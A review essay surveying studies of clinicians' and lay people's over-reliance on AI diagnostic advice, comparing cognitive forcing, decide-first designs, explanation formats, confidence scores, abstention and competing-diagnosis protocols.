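In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which is designing a task so that people must think before they can accept an answer. Some online volunteers had to make their own choice before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These volunteers over-relied on the AI less than those who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But volunteers gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others.

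A design that discourages people from accepting advice can also make them reject good advice. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, a doctor and an AI are both right on 70 and both wrong on five, only the AI is right on 20, and only the doctor is right on five.

| | Sees the advice at once | Has to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer when only the AI is right | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Accepts the AI's answer when only she is right | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
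| Right decisions in all 100 cases | 88 | 87 |

In this invented example, thinking first cuts her acceptance of wrong advice from 60 to 20 per cent, but she makes one more error overall. When she and the AI disagree, the AI is right four times out of five, so thinking first reduces her total errors only if her acceptance of wrong advice falls by more than four times as many percentage points as her acceptance of right advice.

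Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied when 70 US physicians received AI advice. They built an assistant on GPT-4 and gave the physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The 27 physicians in the advice-first group saw the assistant's suggestions before answering. The 43 in the decide-first group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then gave the assistant the case and their answers, and kept or revised those answers. In both groups, the assistant could produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with a critique of each.

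Doctors marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. Scores averaged 85 per cent with advice first, 82 per cent with advice second and 75 per cent with conventional resources. The 75 per cent comes from the advice-second group's answers before they consulted the assistant, so some of their later improvement may have come from thinking again. The assistant alone averaged 87 per cent.

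The advice-first group did not do worse, even though seeing advice first might make people accept it uncritically. One reason is that the assistant was accurate. A physician who would score 75 per cent unaided will usually score higher by relying on advice that scores 87 per cent, even if she relies on it too much. Uncritical acceptance would do harm in the cases where the assistant was wrong, but an average score combines those cases with all the others.

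The decide-first group may also have received less independent advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the assistant's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time in the decide-first group and 3 per cent in the advice-first group. The researchers had told the assistant to ignore the physicians' answers, but it evidently did not always do so. A physician who has missed the right diagnosis gains little from a second opinion that repeats her own. Software could avoid this by generating its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

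The trial was also too small to show which order is better. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.7-point advantage for deciding first to a 7.6-point advantage for seeing the advice first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most, the advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). After the decide-first group saw the advice, their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

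Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they decided before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 631 seconds when they saw the advice first. The 57-second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

Other evidence also suggests that deciding before seeing the AI's advice offers limited protection against wrong advice. In Pesapane and colleagues' small mammography study, radiologists gave in to wrong advice nearly as often when they decided first as when they saw the advice first. Those who decided first had already read the mammogram, so a wish to avoid effort does not easily explain why they changed their answers. They seem to have doubted their own reading once the AI contradicted it. For legal reasons, a hospital might still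 prefer that radiologists decide first, because mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag.

### Explanations that expose errors and explanations that persuade

In the maze experiments, an explanation reduced over-reliance when it made a wrong answer easy to spot. But an explanation can also make advice more convincing without helping anyone check it. Comparing how often people accept right and wrong advice helps to distinguish these effects. An explanation that exposes errors should lead people to accept wrong advice less often and right advice about as often as before, while one that only persuades should lead them to accept both more often.

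Bokov and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which explanations seem to have done little to help clinicians notice errors. In an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues, a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model misled clinicians about acute respiratory failure, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

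#### Radiologists and three kinds of answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats of explanation by having 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

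The table shows how each format changed accuracy and how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's (for the list, its first choice). A range means the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| AI output | Change in accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
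|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning looked much safer than the list, but radiologists matched the AI's wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. These figures therefore do not show that the reasoning exposed more errors, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians to recognise and correct them. When the AI's diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it about as often after seeing faulty reasoning (94 per cent) as after seeing sound reasoning (91 per cent). They do not seem to have judged the answer mainly by the reasoning, though they may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves.

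The results were also better partly because GPT-4 was itself more accurate when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. It was right on 80 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the short answers and 65 per cent for the first diagnosis on the list. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. But it had no significant advantage on cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists scored 95.8 per cent with the list and 94.0 per cent with the reasoning.

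The rates for wrong advice are based on few cases. Of the 20 cases, the AI was wrong on seven when it gave the list, five when it gave the short answer and four when it gave the reasoning. Radiologists may have got the seven cases wrong even without the AI. They did not record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so it is impossible to tell how many of their diagnoses matched the AI's because they relied on it.

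Still, one case shows how a list can mislead. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed a mass in the eye and tumours elsewhere in her body. The step-by-step answer correctly identified a melanoma that had started in the eye, but the list gave five other diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth possibility, which would be an omission error.

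#### Primary care physicians and lay people

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Xuhai Xu and colleagues obtained a different result in a study of skin disease published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they showed medical images and an AI's predictions to primary care physicians and to people without medical training. Some participants also saw explanations, including text from a language model.

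In a study reported in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than lay people did, and they did best when they saw only the prediction. Explanations from a language model increased people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. A vague reason contains little that anyone could check against an image, so its appeal is evidence that explanations can persuade people without helping them check the advice. People also relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before making their own assessment.

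The two studies may be compatible. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, asking GPT-4 for reasoning improved its answers, whereas Xu and colleagues added explanations to the predictions of a separate diagnostic model. The radiologists may therefore have benefited from better advice, even if the reasoning did not help them judge it. The tasks also differ, since a radiologist can check each step of an argument against the patient's history, while a description of a rash may only repeat what the physician has already seen.

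#### More explanation and easier access to evidence

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) added explanations to an AI's suggestions in stages. Twenty-eight clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone, then ten with the AI's suggestion. The next three stages added the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of a tumour, and then the AI's confidence in different parts of that location.

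The extra information did not significantly change how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task. If marking the tumour's location had made checking much easier, they should have found the task less demanding. Their stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale when they first saw the location than when they saw the suggestion alone. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have hidden a benefit or caused the rise in stress.

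Another approach is to make the evidence behind the advice easy to open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or recommend more research. They could open the two documents behind the verdict in the same window. Most named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. An earlier study that the paper cites gave participants links to outside sources, and they opened at least one link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

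The contrast fits the effort explanation, although the tasks were too different to compare directly. Workers in the newer study also used the documents less when they saw a written explanation, so an explanation can partly replace checking. Easy access to sources does not guarantee careful reading. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians adopted most of the wrong answers whose citations appeared to support them.

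### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence score changes a professional's estimate of how likely a particular piece of advice is to be right. According to the checking model, she should then put more effort into uncertain cases and less into the rest. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 100 scans, and seven of them are among the 20 scans where it reports low confidence. A radiologist who checks only those 20 can catch most of the errors with a fifth of the work, but she will miss the three that the AI reported with higher confidence.

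The clinicians in the breast ultrasound study behaved roughly as the model predicts. When the AI's highest probability was below 90 per cent, they agreed with its suggestion less often than when they saw no score, and they took longer to decide. Taken at face value, the published estimates mean they spent about 50 per cent longer on each image. But images that are difficult for the AI may also be difficult for doctors, who would then take longer over them with or without a score. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give clinicians the same images and show the score to only some of them.

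Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence scores led to over-reliance and made the clinicians less accurate, but their results do not support this well. Clinicians did not agree with the AI significantly more often when its confidence was high. Their accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low scores (p = 0.675). Oddly, only the smaller difference was significant, so the two p-values may have been switched. If so, the significant finding would be that clinicians did worse on images where the AI was unsure, perhaps because those images were harder.

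### Advising on fewer cases

An AI can also abstain from advising on some cases, which leaves the professional with less advice to compare with her own opinion. If the effort of comparing discourages professionals from taking good advice, they will probably accept a larger share of the advice the AI still gives.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in their personal finance experiment with 455 participants. Each participant made eight decisions, choosing an option before seeing the AI's response. In the abstention group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

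| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived expertise (115 people)** | | |
| Accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Mental burden, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| **Lower perceived expertise (340 people)** | | |
| Accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden, from 1 to 5 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The fall in acceptance among people with lower perceived expertise could be due to chance. Self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention, 61 per cent in the abstention group and 57 per cent in the group that always received advice. Afterwards, the rates were 67 per cent in the abstention group and 41 per cent in the other group.

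The lighter burden fits the effort explanation, but Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that it explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of difference in acceptance among self-rated experts. The difference may also have arisen because the group that always received advice got less useful advice. On two decisions, the AI recommended an equally good alternative even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that people who experienced more of these disagreements accepted less advice later, but they did not vary the number of disagreements separately.

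Because the advice was always sound, the experiment cannot show whether abstention makes people better at rejecting errors. A medical AI would presumably abstain when it was unsure, so the advice it did give would be right more often. Doctors would then have less reason to check that advice, and would work alone on the cases that were hardest for the AI. They would also need to know when the AI had abstained. If a bleed detector left uncertain scans unflagged without indicating that it had abstained, a radiologist could assume those scans showed no bleed.

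### Arguing for two diagnoses

A professional cannot simply accept an AI's advice when the AI argues for two different answers. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes an experiment based on this idea, written while the researchers were still collecting data. Medical students and clinicians in Milan diagnose five cases with a single recommendation and its explanation, then five with two competing diagnoses. For some participants, one system presents both diagnoses, and for others, two systems each defend one.

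The study has no results yet. If people over-rely on advice because accepting it is easy, having to choose between two arguments should make them think. But at least one of the arguments supports a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers have written both to be persuasive. A doctor who would have accepted a correct recommendation may choose the wrong diagnosis instead. If neither diagnosis is right, she may not consider a third, as Spitzer and colleagues suspect happened with the list of five.

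Fregosi and colleagues will measure accuracy, confidence and how much participants feel the decision is their own. Everyone receives single recommendations first, so any improvement in the second half could come from practice. They acknowledge this and suggest varying the order in future studies.

### Comparing the measures

A useful measure should reduce acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice, and should take little time. The table compares the measures on these three points.

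| Measure | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first instead of seeing advice first (Everett and colleagues) | Unclear from average scores | Unclear, but final diagnoses and next steps were worse | About one minute more per case, possibly by chance |
| Step-by-step reasoning instead of a short answer (Spitzer and colleagues) | About the same | Slightly higher | About 190 words to read instead of 60 |
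| List of five diagnoses instead of a short answer (Spitzer and colleagues) | Higher, though on different cases | Slightly lower | About 210 words to read instead of 60 |
| Low confidence score instead of no score (Rezaeian and colleagues) | Lower agreement overall, with right and wrong advice combined | Lower agreement overall, with right and wrong advice combined | Longer decisions |
| Abstaining on some cases instead of always advising (Wolczynski and colleagues) | Not tested | Higher among self-rated experts | Less advice to read |
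| Two competing diagnoses instead of one (Fregosi and colleagues) | No results yet | No results yet | No results yet |

Cognitive forcing has the clearest evidence of reducing acceptance of wrong advice, but that evidence comes from online volunteers, who disliked the designs that worked best. Among the studies of clinicians in the table, only the one by Spitzer and colleagues reports results separately for right and wrong advice, and neither of the longer formats it tested reduced acceptance of wrong advice.

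The choice of measure depends partly on the AI. If the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the doctor, as in the invented example of 100 cases, a measure can do more harm than good even if it leads the doctor to reject only a little good advice. If the AI is weaker, or if its errors do much more harm than the doctor's, it could be worthwhile to have the doctor decide before seeing the AI's advice, even if this adds a minute per case. For a doctor who sees 30 patients a day, that is an extra half hour of work, so a hospital might require this step only for decisions where wrong advice would be most dangerous.
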